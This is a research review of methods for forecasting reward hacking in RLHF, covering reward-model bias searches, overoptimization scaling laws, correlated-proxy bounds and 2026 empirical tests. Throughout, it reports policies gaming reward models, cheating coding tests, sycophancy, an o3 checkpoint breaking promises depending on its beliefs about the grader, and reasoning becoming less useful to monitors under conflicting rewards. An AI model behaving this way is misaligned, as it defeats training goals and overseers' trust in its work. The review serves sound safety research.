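In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) look for biases in a trained reward model instead of in its training data. They sample responses on a topic from several language models, score them, and ask another language model what the high-scoring ones have in common. They don't mention biases in this request because the model might then just repeat known ones. To test each suggested attribute, they rewrite responses with and without it. They count it as a bias if it raises the average reward but an AI judge usually prefers the responses without it. They then keep the most promising suggestions, ask for variations and repeat the process.

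They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time. The search produced 17 candidate biases in 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of them held up on new prompts. The most surprising was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics.

| Round | Attribute | Average change in reward | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
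| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first hint to look at spacing came from a single typo in a sampled response. Without it, the search might never have covered spacing, so failing to find a bias is weak evidence that none exists.

Another candidate was a brief quotation from an official, with no citation, in answers about events that never happened. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was part of a broader bias, so they tested invented details in general. These raised the reward by 2.5 on average, but the judge preferred them only 16% of the time. A search may therefore describe only one case of a wider problem, and a developer who penalized only unsourced quotations would not fix the rest.

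In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. They check each explanation by adding the behaviour it names to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the first change raises the reward and the second lowers it, they use the explanation as a positive example in further training. On new pairs, 38 to 48% of the trained model's explanations passed both checks, compared with 35 to 38% for GPT-4o. Because more than half failed at least one check, a developer would need to run the checks before relying on any explanation.

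From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, they found six possible biases: padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details, broadening the topic, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. Nobody gave the explainer these categories, but its training data included examples of known reward hacking, and several of the six closely resemble familiar biases.

He and colleagues then retrained the reward model on pairs in which the worse response showed one of these behaviours. Its pass rate on RewardHackBench rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Using an equal amount of ordinary preference data instead raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the discovered biases. Their main experiments test reward models and don't show whether a policy would use the six behaviours.

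### Whether policies reach the exploits that a search finds

An attacker may find exploits that no policy would ever reach and miss the ones that policies do reach. The results of Bukharin and colleagues support the first part of this objection. In their simulation, a stronger reward model supplied the true reward. On every new test prompt, the attacker wrote responses that scored above average on the target but among the worst few percent by the true reward. The overtrained ordinary policy did this on 1.3% of the prompts and mostly wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

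More optimization pressure might eventually lead a policy to the stranger exploits. Suppose an exploit earns a fixed bonus over all other responses. Under the exact formula for penalized training, it makes up half of the trained policy's responses when β times the bonus equals the logarithm of the odds against it in the base policy. That logarithm is about 6.9 for an exploit that appears in one in a thousand of the base policy's responses and 27.6 for one that appears in one in a trillion, so the rarer exploit needs four times as much pressure for the same bonus.

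A developer could try to use this to rank the exploits that a search finds. But EleutherAI's experiments showed that the starting frequencies of such rare exploits are hard to estimate.

The second part of the objection is more serious, because a search based on disagreement can steer away from common exploits. Suppose both reward models were trained on labels from the same annotators and both give a flattering response a score of 2. With λ = 10, the attacker's reward for flattery is 2 − 20 = −18, so it learns to avoid flattery. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss errors shared by all the reward models. In their simulation, disagreement between two reward models correlated with quality at −0.70 in the attacker's text, but at only −0.05 in ordinary samples. Disagreement can therefore help detect bad text when it is bizarre, but it is nearly useless for the text that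 policies usually write.

Using a different judge doesn't fully solve this. People judged 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model successful, but a 405-billion-parameter Llama model classified only 24% as successful. An automated search that relied on that Llama model would have discarded most of the exploits it found.

Still, unnatural attacks seem somewhat related to what policies do. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* compared policies trained on reward models repaired in different ways. The Llama policy's sycophancy rate was 68% with the original reward model, 48% with one retrained on attacks that exploit disagreement, and 43% with one retrained on the Hacker's more natural text. The cheating rates on programming tests were 57%, 36% and 32%, respectively. But the comparison didn't include a reward model retrained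 on an equal amount of ordinary data, and such retraining accounted for most of the gain in He and colleagues' experiment.

The feature searches are less likely to find unreachable exploits because they start from responses that models wrote, although the triple spaces show that the searches can drift away from such responses. A probe run, such as those of Li and colleagues, searches with the training algorithm itself, so a policy can reach any exploit it finds. It can miss exploits that would appear only after the run ends.

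## Whether correlations measured before training survive optimization

A forecast from covariances assumes that whatever correlates with high reward in the base policy's samples will still correlate with it later. Training makes that assumption less reliable, because it moves the policy towards responses that were rare in those samples. This is partly why other researchers prefer to simulate training, run probes or attack the reward model.

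Two correlations can break down during optimization. The correlation between an attribute and the aggregate reward determines which behaviour spreads, and the correlation between the aggregate and true rewards determines whether that spread is harmful.

### How a rare response can reverse a forecast

Suppose half of the base policy's responses have some attribute, such as a confident tone. Responses without it earn 0. Responses with it earn −1 with probability 0.99 and +10 with probability 0.01, which averages −0.89. The reward gap is therefore −0.89, and a first-order forecast would be that the attribute will become less common.

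The exact formula for penalized training multiplies each response's probability by exp(βr), where β is the optimization pressure. For responses with the attribute, the average multiplier is

m = 0.99 · exp(−β) + 0.01 · exp(10β)

and for the others it is 1, so the attribute's new share is m / (1 + m).

| β | First-order forecast of the share | Exact share | Responses earning +10, as a share of all |
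|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 48% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 48% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 68% | 48% |
| 1 | 28% | over 99% | 99% |

The forecast direction is correct at β = 0.3 but wrong at β = 0.5, where responses that were originally 0.5% of the total make up almost half of it. This is reward hacking if those responses are exploits, but a brilliant answer could also earn a reward of +10.

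*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* used 64 agreeing responses per prompt. A sample of 64 responses with the attribute has a 53% chance of containing no +10 responses. If it contains one, its average reward is still −0.83, so the reward gap still has the wrong sign. The exact formula does better with that sample, predicting a share of 74% at β = 0.5, but it predicts 38% with a sample that contains none. A forecaster would need about 300 responses with the attribute for a 95% chance of seeing at least one +10 response.

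Best-of-N could also give false reassurance. In this example, the attribute's share falls to about 4% at N = 7, is only 8% at N = 16, and doesn't exceed one half again until N = 139.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves with a similar example that such reversals are possible. In its best-of-N test, however, average gaps did predict the direction. Reversals can also occur without extreme rewards, as in the three-behaviour model, where solving gained at first and then lost to guessing.

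### Early experiments on the true reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulators of road traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, and in the Atari game Riverraid. The true reward fell in five cases, and in four of them the agents' behaviour changed abruptly as their networks got larger. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded average speed. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge onto the highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted this change.

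Pan and colleagues also checked whether the flawed rewards were unrelated to the true ones. They took one checkpoint from the first 1% of training and another with the highest flawed reward, ran each 30 times, and correlated the flawed and true rewards across runs. The correlation was lower at the later checkpoint but still high. It was positive in most cases, including some with hacking, so a positive correlation did not rule hacking out. But it was informative, because the most strongly correlated pairs showed no hacking and the negatively correlated pairs showed the most.

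The true reward can fall while its correlation with the training reward stays high. One possible reason is that both rewards depend on conditions the agent doesn't control. Light traffic, for example, can raise both speed and the true reward whatever the agent does. A language model's prompts are also outside its control. A more useful correlation would be measured across different decisions made from the same starting situation.

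The type of flaw mattered too. The true reward fell with one of the four rewards that used the right attributes but weighted them wrongly, and with four of the five that measured something else or only part of what mattered. But these counts depend mainly on comparing networks of different sizes. When agents trained for longer in Riverraid, a misweighted reward that had seemed harmless also lowered the true reward.

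Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the same decline in language models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. Its preferences served as training data for smaller reward models, and its scores served as the true reward. Gao and colleagues then optimized policies against the smaller models. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the true reward changed by roughly

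best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are positive numbers that they fitted to the results. Both curves rise and then fall. Under best-of-N, the true reward is back at its starting level when the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Under reinforcement learning, this takes about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

A correlation measured before training can help estimate a in the best-of-N formula, but not b. For penalized training at low optimization pressure, the covariance rule implies that the true reward rises by about √2 · ρ · σ · d, where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards and σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. The initial slope, √2 · ρ · σ, corresponds to a. Suppose two reward models both have a correlation of 0.5 with a true reward whose standard deviation is 1, so that a is about 0.71 for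 both. If b is 0.1 for one and 0.2 for the other, the true reward peaks at KL divergences of 12.5 and 3.1, respectively.

Trends in b may be predictable in other ways. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it also fit data up to N = 60,000. They also found that b fell smoothly as reward models got larger. But these forecasts require true scores for responses that selection has already favoured, and a sample from the base policy can't supply those.

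Random error in the measured reward doesn't explain why the true reward falls. If the measured reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and noise each follow a bell curve, the true reward rises by ρ² times as much as the measured one, where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. With a correlation of 0.7, the true reward would rise about half as fast and never fall. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better at every length found in that data but stop improving at some greater length.

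They also tried policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. By contrast, Pan and colleagues saw abrupt changes in larger networks, and two sizes are too few to rule out such changes here.

### Why the true reward can rise before it falls

The decline can happen even if the reward model doesn't fail on unfamiliar text. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains it with geometry. Each policy is described by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes it a point in a region with flat walls. Each reward has a direction in which it rises fastest. If the directions of the training reward and the true reward are less than 90° apart, following the training reward's direction raises both until the policy reaches a wall. To raise the training reward further, the policy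 must then move along the wall, which may lower the true reward.

Suppose a policy's correctness x and politeness y both start at zero, and limited effort requires x + y/2 ≤ 1. The designers want only correctness, but the reward is x + y, which points 45° away from the direction of correctness. Training raises both qualities to 0.67, where the policy reaches the effort limit. Further training lowers correctness and raises politeness by twice as much, until correctness is back at 0 and politeness is 2.

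With a reward of x + 0.4y, the angle is 22°. Correctness now reaches 0.83 at the wall and continues to 1, because politeness earns too little reward for the effort it takes. If the two qualities vary equally and independently in the base policy's samples, correctness has a correlation of 0.71 with the first reward and 0.93 with the second. The correlation that separates the two outcomes is 0.89, but this threshold depends on how much effort politeness takes, which may not be possible to infer from those samples.

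Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small artificial environments and found a rise followed by a fall in 19.3% of them. They also derived a rule for when to stop training:

stop when reward gained per unit of movement < sin(θ) × length of the reward vector

where θ is the largest angle that the designers think possible. In both examples, a developer who knew the true angle would stop at the wall. This prevents the collapse in the first case but sacrifices 17% of the achievable correctness in the second. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, at an average cost of 10 to 44% of the reward depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds.

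### Errors with heavy tails

Developers use KL penalties partly to keep a policy among responses that the reward model scores reliably. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail when the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that larger errors become rarer more slowly than under any exponential decay. If the true reward isn't also heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high average scores from the reward model with arbitrarily small KL divergence and almost no gain in true reward.

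For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy that makes such errors with probability 10/t raises its average reward by about 10 or more. With t = 1,000, the policy has to raise the probability of these errors from one in a billion to one in a hundred, which requires a KL divergence of about 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, the KL divergence is only about 0.0003, and 99.999% of responses are as good as before. No ordinary sample from the base policy would contain an error of either size. The theorem establishes that such policies exist, but training may not find them.

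Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models and mostly found light tails. Scores from one of them, Starling 7B, roughly followed a bell curve across 16,000 responses from a Llama model. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so more extreme scores may exist.

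Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if quality is unbounded and errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. But Gao and colleagues observed the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in real reward models depend on response quality.

Such dependence can do damage even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write poor, middling and excellent responses, worth 0, 1 and 2. The reward model scores the poor and excellent ones correctly but gives each middling one either 4 or −2, with equal probability. The correlation between reward and quality is 0.43. As β increases, average quality rises from 1 to about 1.23 and then falls back towards 1, because the policy ends up writing only the middling responses that score 4.

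### What a known correlation can guarantee

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make the base policy part of the definition of hacking. They call a reward an *r-correlated proxy* if its correlation with the true reward is r, which must be positive, over what the base policy does. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. They prove that

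true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Both gains are changes from the base policy, measured in that policy's standard deviations. The *χ² divergence* is the average, over the new policy's responses, of each response's new probability divided by its old one, minus 1. The bound assumes that r is correct for the base policy and that the new policy never gives a response the base policy couldn't give. It holds for errors of any size on rare responses, as long as r accounts for them.

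The bound guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²) · χ²). For best-of-N, χ² is (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), and we can work out what this condition requires if rewards are normally distributed.

| N | χ² | Proxy gain | Correlation needed to guarantee improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.03 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 7.26 | 1.77 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 31.3 | 2.34 | 0.91 |

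A correlation of 0.5 is enough to guarantee that best-of-4 improves quality, but not that best-of-16 does. Quality may well still rise when the correlation is too low to guarantee it.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training method by subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the reward. This punishes rare exploits much more than a KL penalty does. If a policy raises a one-in-a-million response to 5%, the KL divergence is about 0.49 and the χ² divergence is about 2,500.

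They tested the penalty in five environments, three of them adapted from Pan and colleagues. In the fourth, a language model was trained on a small reward model, while a larger one supplied the true reward. In the fifth, a robot meant to water tomatoes could earn reward by standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looked watered. In all five, the training reward correlated with the true reward under the base policy. The table shows the median true reward over five runs.

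| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Best χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Training without a penalty led to hacking in all five, despite the positive correlations. The last column somewhat overstates how well the penalties would work in practice, because it uses the type and strength of penalty that gave the highest true reward, which a developer who can't measure true reward couldn't identify. For the language model, the usual KL penalty reached 16.81, so the advantage of χ² was small.

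In longer tasks, it matters whether the penalty compares the agent's actions with the base policy's or compares the situations those actions lead to. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy each time acts almost the same way, but the patient's glucose can end up far outside the healthy range. Penalties on actions alone didn't beat the base policy in the glucose environment. For a language model that writes a single response, the two comparisons are the same.

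Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against every true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy. For any policy, they can compute the least favourable one, under which

true gain = r · proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − proxy gain²)

with gains in the same units as before. Training then maximizes this worst case. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1.1, it guarantees a true gain of 0.61, while the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees 0.46. But a little algebra shows that both formulas are positive under exactly the same condition. The newer one promises larger improvements without clearing any policy that the older one couldn't.

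Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than the earlier method in five environments, which is unsurprising because they train on the worst case. They also report higher average rewards and less variation across a wide range of correlations, which is more informative. Their guarantee has the same gap as the earlier one, because the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward can be where the base policy never goes.

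Both methods also need a value for r. To estimate it, a developer has to obtain true scores for a sample of the base policy's responses, and that sample can miss the rare responses that reversed the forecast in the first example.

### Measuring the covariances again during training

A policy can also begin to act on its beliefs about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Apollo Research with OpenAI, July 2026) reported that a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 broke a promise 87% of the time when researchers had taught it that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they had taught it that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time, so a forecaster who sampled only that checkpoint would have underestimated how much the model's honesty would come to depend on its beliefs about the grader.

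The most direct way to find out how long a correlation lasts is to keep measuring it. Under the formula for penalized training, a small increase in pressure changes an attribute in proportion to its covariance with the reward under the *current* policy. In the first example, the reward gap becomes positive at β = 0.21, when the attribute's share is at its lowest, 47%. The share doesn't pass 50% again until β = 0.34. By β = 0.21, the +10 responses make up 9% of responses with the attribute, so a new sample of 64 would almost certainly include some. A forecaster who measured again at that point could predict the reversal.

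Researchers could track the covariances during a real run by saving a checkpoint about every ten steps and sampling responses to the same prompts from each one. They would score the responses with both the training reward and a trusted measure of quality, then compute the covariances within each prompt. If the first covariances keep their signs until most of the change in behaviour is over, samples from the base policy are enough to forecast runs of that length. If the signs change but the repeated measurements add up to the observed change in behaviour, the covariance rule works and only needs fresh data. If they don't add up, something else is changing the policy, such as parameters that several behaviours share, and better sampling wouldn't fix the forecast.

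The evidence so far is mixed. In Lu and Jiang's mathematics runs, accuracy fell even though almost no covariances were negative, which points to the third possibility. In the reward-model edits of Wang and colleagues, the forecasts of quality were accurate early on but had failed by step 200. Measuring the covariances again at steps in between would help show whether the rule had failed or the original measurements were out of date.

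## Whether the forecasts hold once a policy is trained

A developer mainly needs to know whether a forecast comes true, whatever evidence it uses. Several teams tested this in 2026, and some committed to their predictions before training began.

### What makes a test fair

A forecaster who makes a prediction before training also has to set the threshold for counting it as correct before training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, predicted for 16 runs whether hacking would end below 2% of responses or at 10% or more. Thirteen predictions held. The other three runs ended between the two thresholds, at 2.19%, 3.44% and 7.9%, each closer to the predicted one. If the researchers had chosen a single cutoff of 6% after seeing the results, they could have reported 16 correct predictions out of 16.

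The forecast also has to beat a simple alternative. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes a search for programming tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions. When checked against a leaderboard, the audit's unverified flags did about as well as random flags, so passing that check is not enough to validate an audit.

A fair test also includes some runs the forecaster expects to be safe and some exploits the testers didn't plant. Planting an exploit determines in advance what the forecaster has to look for. Exploits that arise naturally seem common enough to study. In the same audit, 19.4% of 873 attempts from a coding model's training data passed their tests even though they behaved differently from the correct fix on a case the task describes.

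### Naming the exploit before training

Lyu and colleagues come closest to meeting these conditions. They used exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step, to predict which pattern a policy would exploit first, and then trained the policies.

Across 24 runs, exposure had a 0.974 chance of ranking a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one, where guessing gives 0.5. Among the simpler scores, the judge's acceptance rate for the pattern reached 0.937 and the pattern's frequency reached 0.847. The acceptance rate is nearly as good as exposure at separating exploited patterns from the rest, but much worse at picking the one that spreads first.

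Predicting that less accurate judges would be exploited more scored 0.379, which is worse than guessing. For example, on hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy on ordinary answers in all three runs, but exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer 63% of the time, compared with 13% for the other.

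Lyu and colleagues also tested three judges that they hadn't used to develop the forecast. An exposure threshold of 1.92, the lowest at which a pattern had spread in the earlier runs, correctly classified eight of nine cases by whether exploitation occurred. Always predicting exploitation would have been right in five. They had predicted one of the eight, a case without exploitation, in advance. The judge in that case, a 35-billion-parameter model, accepted almost nothing except the brace, which the policy rarely produced. But the same threshold would have given false alarms on easy problems, where no pattern spread.

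In each of four further runs, they blocked one pattern by rule and recorded a new prediction. Three of the four predictions were right, while predictions based on acceptance rate alone would have been wrong every time. In the failed case, they expected the policy to imitate a system message, a pattern the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge already accepted 26% of all the policy's responses, so the imitation earned barely more reward than average and GRPO gave it almost no advantage. The pattern with the third-highest exposure spread instead.

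All six forecasts were right for the runs with only two planted patterns, but each was a choice between two options. Guessing would get all six right one time in 64, or one time in eight if the two runs of each setting always had the same winner.

The forecasts of timing were less accurate. Lyu and colleagues recorded a 90% range for each onset, and the onset fell within it whenever they had named the right pattern. In the six runs with two patterns, though, onset came at 62 to 73% of the predicted step, so a developer who planned to stop just before that step would have stopped too late every time.

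### The sign of a covariance in real training

Li and colleagues' audit experiments come close to testing the covariance rule directly. Their policies earned reward by passing a check that they could cheat, and a reliable check then examined some of the responses that passed. In the programming runs, a pass earned 3.5, an ordinary failure 0.5, and a hack caught by the reliable check −2.5. If every passing response in a group is a hack and the reliable check catches them all, every advantage in the group changes sign.

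Before training, the researchers sampled responses to about 1,000 prompts from the starting checkpoint. For each way of choosing what to audit, they added up the advantages of the responses that hacked in each group and divided by the group's size. Because the advantages in a group average zero, this number equals the covariance between hacking and advantage within the group. If the total over all groups is positive, hacking should persist, and if it is negative, training should suppress it.

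The forecasts had the right sign in 33 of 39 runs. The most informative runs used the same auditing method with different budgets. When the researchers audited a tenth of the passing responses, starting with the groups that had the fewest passes, hacking ended at 40.2% and 45.0% in two runs. When they audited a fifth, it ended at 0.12% and 0.27%. They had predicted all four outcomes before training. A rule of thumb such as "audits reduce hacking" would not have predicted all four.

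The 39 runs provide far fewer than 39 independent tests. Thirteen of them repeat five audit designs from one checkpoint with different random seeds, so the forecaster made only five distinct predictions for those runs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the method with a simple baseline. About a quarter of the responses at the starting checkpoints were already hacks, so the runs test forecasts of whether an established exploit will continue, not whether a new one will appear.

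The size of the covariance did not reliably predict how much hacking occurred. One design had a covariance of −0.002, too close to zero to be much of a forecast, and it did not suppress hacking in either of its runs. Another design made the covariance more negative than the standard method did, yet hacking ended at 47.8%, compared with 31.3% for the standard method. The researchers couldn't identify the cause.

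### Forecasts from how two components fit together

In March 2026, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues published a forecasting method that requires no measurements. It applies to rewards with two components, one that scores a model's written reasoning and one that scores only its final output. The forecaster sorts each pair of components into one of three types.

The components are *in conflict* if the reasoning that earns the first reward can't describe the computation needed for the second. They are *orthogonal* if some reasoning can both earn the first reward and describe that computation. For example, a reward for writing in capital letters doesn't stop a model from describing what it is doing. They are *aligned* if earning the first reward requires computation that also improves the output. The reasoning is predicted to become less useful to someone monitoring the model if the components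 are in conflict, stay equally useful if they are orthogonal, and become more useful if they are aligned.

The researchers trained language models on different pairs of reward components in two environments, one where the model inserts backdoors into code and one where it tracks a series of coin flips. Monitoring got worse when the components conflicted, as with a length penalty on the coin-flip reasoning, but not with the other two types of pair. The researchers couldn't test whether aligned components improve monitoring, because the measure was already at its maximum.

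This result, which includes predictions of safety, is encouraging for a forecast that uses only a description of the reward. However, some of the tests used in-context learning instead of full reinforcement learning, so they are weaker evidence about what training does. Conflicting rewards were also harder for models to earn, so a short run might not show the predicted damage. The researchers acknowledge that the sorting still depends on judgment. A stronger test would have several people sort the same pairs independently before training and report how often they agree.

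Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, tested a forecast about partial credit. A 1.7-billion-parameter model received prompts with two extra constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint the response met, and another gave 1 only if it met both. Their theory suggests that partial credit will cause problems when the policy already meets one constraint much more often than the other, because training then reinforces the common, half-correct responses before it finds many fully correct ones.

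In some runs, the model did learn only the easier constraint under partial credit, while it learned both under the stricter reward. When the model met both constraints about equally often at the start, both rewards tended to work. But the starting frequencies alone didn't determine the outcome. In other runs where they were very unequal, the model quickly learned both constraints under partial credit, even though the stricter reward failed.

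### Benchmark scores as forecasts

Most developers who want to compare reward models before training use a benchmark. Each prompt comes with one good response and one or more bad ones, and a reward model's accuracy is the share of prompts for which it scores the good response highest. Choosing the most accurate reward model amounts to forecasting that it will produce the best policy.

By 2024 there was evidence against this. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, scores on RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark, correlated negatively with the performance of the policies trained on them. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, and treated each in turn as the true reward. They then measured how much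 of the achievable improvement in that reward a policy gained when it was optimized for one of the others.

Reward model accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this improvement under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce very different policies. For mathematics prompts, the correlation was 0.61 under best-of-N but only 0.15 under PPO. These figures may be optimistic for real reward models, because random label flips aren't biased toward any particular behavior, while human raters may consistently favor length or flattery.

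Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark with mostly new prompts. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance after best-of-16 selection. They also trained policies with PPO on 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they were built from a different starting model than the policy.

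Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each reward model across a variety of training settings. This is a sensible way to measure how good a policy can get, but it hides reward hacking, because a policy that improved and then collapsed would look as successful as one that kept its gains.

Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models against 13 reward models, with three runs per combination. They used another reward model to supply the true reward. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. One reason is that every ranking mistake lowers accuracy equally. Suppose the policy's responses to a prompt have an average reward of 0.5, and the reward model gives a good response 0.2 and a bad one 0.3. The ranking is wrong, but training will generally make both responses rarer because they score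 below average. If the bad response had scored 0.8, the mistake would have lowered accuracy by the same amount, but training would have reinforced the bad response.

Shang and colleagues therefore also tried ignoring mistakes in which every bad response scores below the policy's average. This usually predicted the outcome better, but the correlations stayed below 0.4. Even with a perfect correlation, a developer could predict only how much quality will change, not which exploit to expect. A reward model that the policy learns nothing from and one that causes hacking could have the same low score.

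### How the forecasts compare

The table includes the distortion index from *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026). Entries without a number describe the general result.

| Forecast | What it predicts | Evidence used | Kind of test | Outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*) | Direction of sycophancy | Scored responses | Best-of-N | Right for both groups of prompts | Little evidence from training |
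| Covariance (Wang and colleagues) | Effects of reward-model edits | Samples before the edit | Reward training | 20 of 20 consistent directions | Obvious method did as well |
| Covariance under audits (Li and colleagues) | Whether hacking persists | Starting checkpoint | GRPO | 33 of 39 runs | No simple baseline |
| Distortion index (*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*) | Which qualities suffer | Reward weights and true weights | None | Unknown | True weights are hard to get |
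| Easiest component (Li and colleagues) | Which component takes over | Success rates, probe runs | GRPO | Usually the easier one | Some runs escaped |
| Starting frequency (Prime Intellect) | When a word spreads | Base samples | Reward training | Rarer words usually slower | Planted word |
| Simulation (Deng and colleagues) | Onset | Ten smaller runs | GRPO with new recipes | 11.3% median error | Needs a known exploit |
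| Early trend (EleutherAI) | Whether an exploit passes 10% | First checkpoints | Fine-tuning | Score of 0.90 to 1.00 | Easy comparisons |
| Exposure (Lyu and colleagues) | First exploit | Judge audit, base samples | GRPO | 12 of 12 main runs with exploitation | Planted habits |
| Adversarial search (Bukharin and colleagues) | Possible exploits | Attacks on the reward model | Comparison with overtrained policies | Policies rarely wrote such text | Finds exploits out of reach |
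| Sorting components (Kaufmann and colleagues) | Whether reasoning stays useful for monitoring | Description of the reward | Training, in-context learning | Worse only when in conflict | Relies on judgment |
| Benchmark accuracy (Malik and colleagues; Shang and colleagues) | Quality of the trained policy | Ranked responses | Best-of-N, policy training | 0.87 for best-of-N, under 0.4 in training | Ignores the policy |

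Most of the successful forecasts concern exploits the researchers planted or already knew about. Lyu and colleagues had to plant theirs. Even if a judge had accepted every exploit the original policy wrote, the exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times less than that of any pattern that spread first. In three control runs without planted habits, no exploit spread within 300 steps. The forecast therefore applies to policies that already have several bad habits and can't predict that a policy will invent a new one. The researchers' detectors also recognize only 14 kinds of exploit, so any other kind wouldn't have counted against the forecast.

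The policies were also small, mostly between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. A larger model can solve more problems honestly, so exploits compete with more honest solutions, but the larger model may also find exploits that a small one would never write. Because these effects oppose each other, successful forecasts for small models are weak evidence that forecasts will hold for large ones. Deng and colleagues did use runs of a smaller model to forecast a larger one, but both models used the same known loopholes.

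Most forecasts that did well predicted only a direction or a winner. That is often enough to choose between two rewards, but deciding whether a run is worth the risk also requires an estimate of how much hacking will occur. A forecast can get the direction right whether 2% of responses turn out to be hacks or half of them do.

Testing forecasts with best-of-N makes them look more accurate than they are. In both benchmark studies that tried best-of-N and PPO, the scores predicted best-of-N results more accurately than PPO results. Best-of-N only picks from responses that the base policy already writes, while training changes what the policy writes and reinforces some of the new responses. The sycophancy test relied mainly on best-of-N, so it should count for less than a test that trains a policy for each group of prompts.

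### Why acting on a forecast makes it harder to check

If a developer forecasts that a policy will learn to guess and changes the reward before training, the training run doesn't test the forecast, even if the policy guesses, because the forecast was about a different reward. If the policy doesn't guess, the change may have worked, or the policy might never have guessed under the old reward either. Training a policy on the old reward could have settled this, but the developer didn't do so.

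The masking runs of Lyu and colleagues largely avoid this problem. Each repeated an earlier run with the same judge, starting policy and random seed, so the researchers knew what happened when they blocked nothing. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern that had spread first in the earlier run, a different one took over, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. Without the earlier run for comparison, a developer who blocked the predicted exploit might have seen a different one appear and mistakenly concluded that the forecast was wrong.

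Even forecasts that are right on average tend to be too optimistic for the recipe that looks safest. Suppose ten training recipes would all lead to hacking at step 100, and such forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of 20 steps. The latest of the ten forecasts will be about step 131 on average, so a developer who picks that recipe will usually see hacking earlier than forecast.

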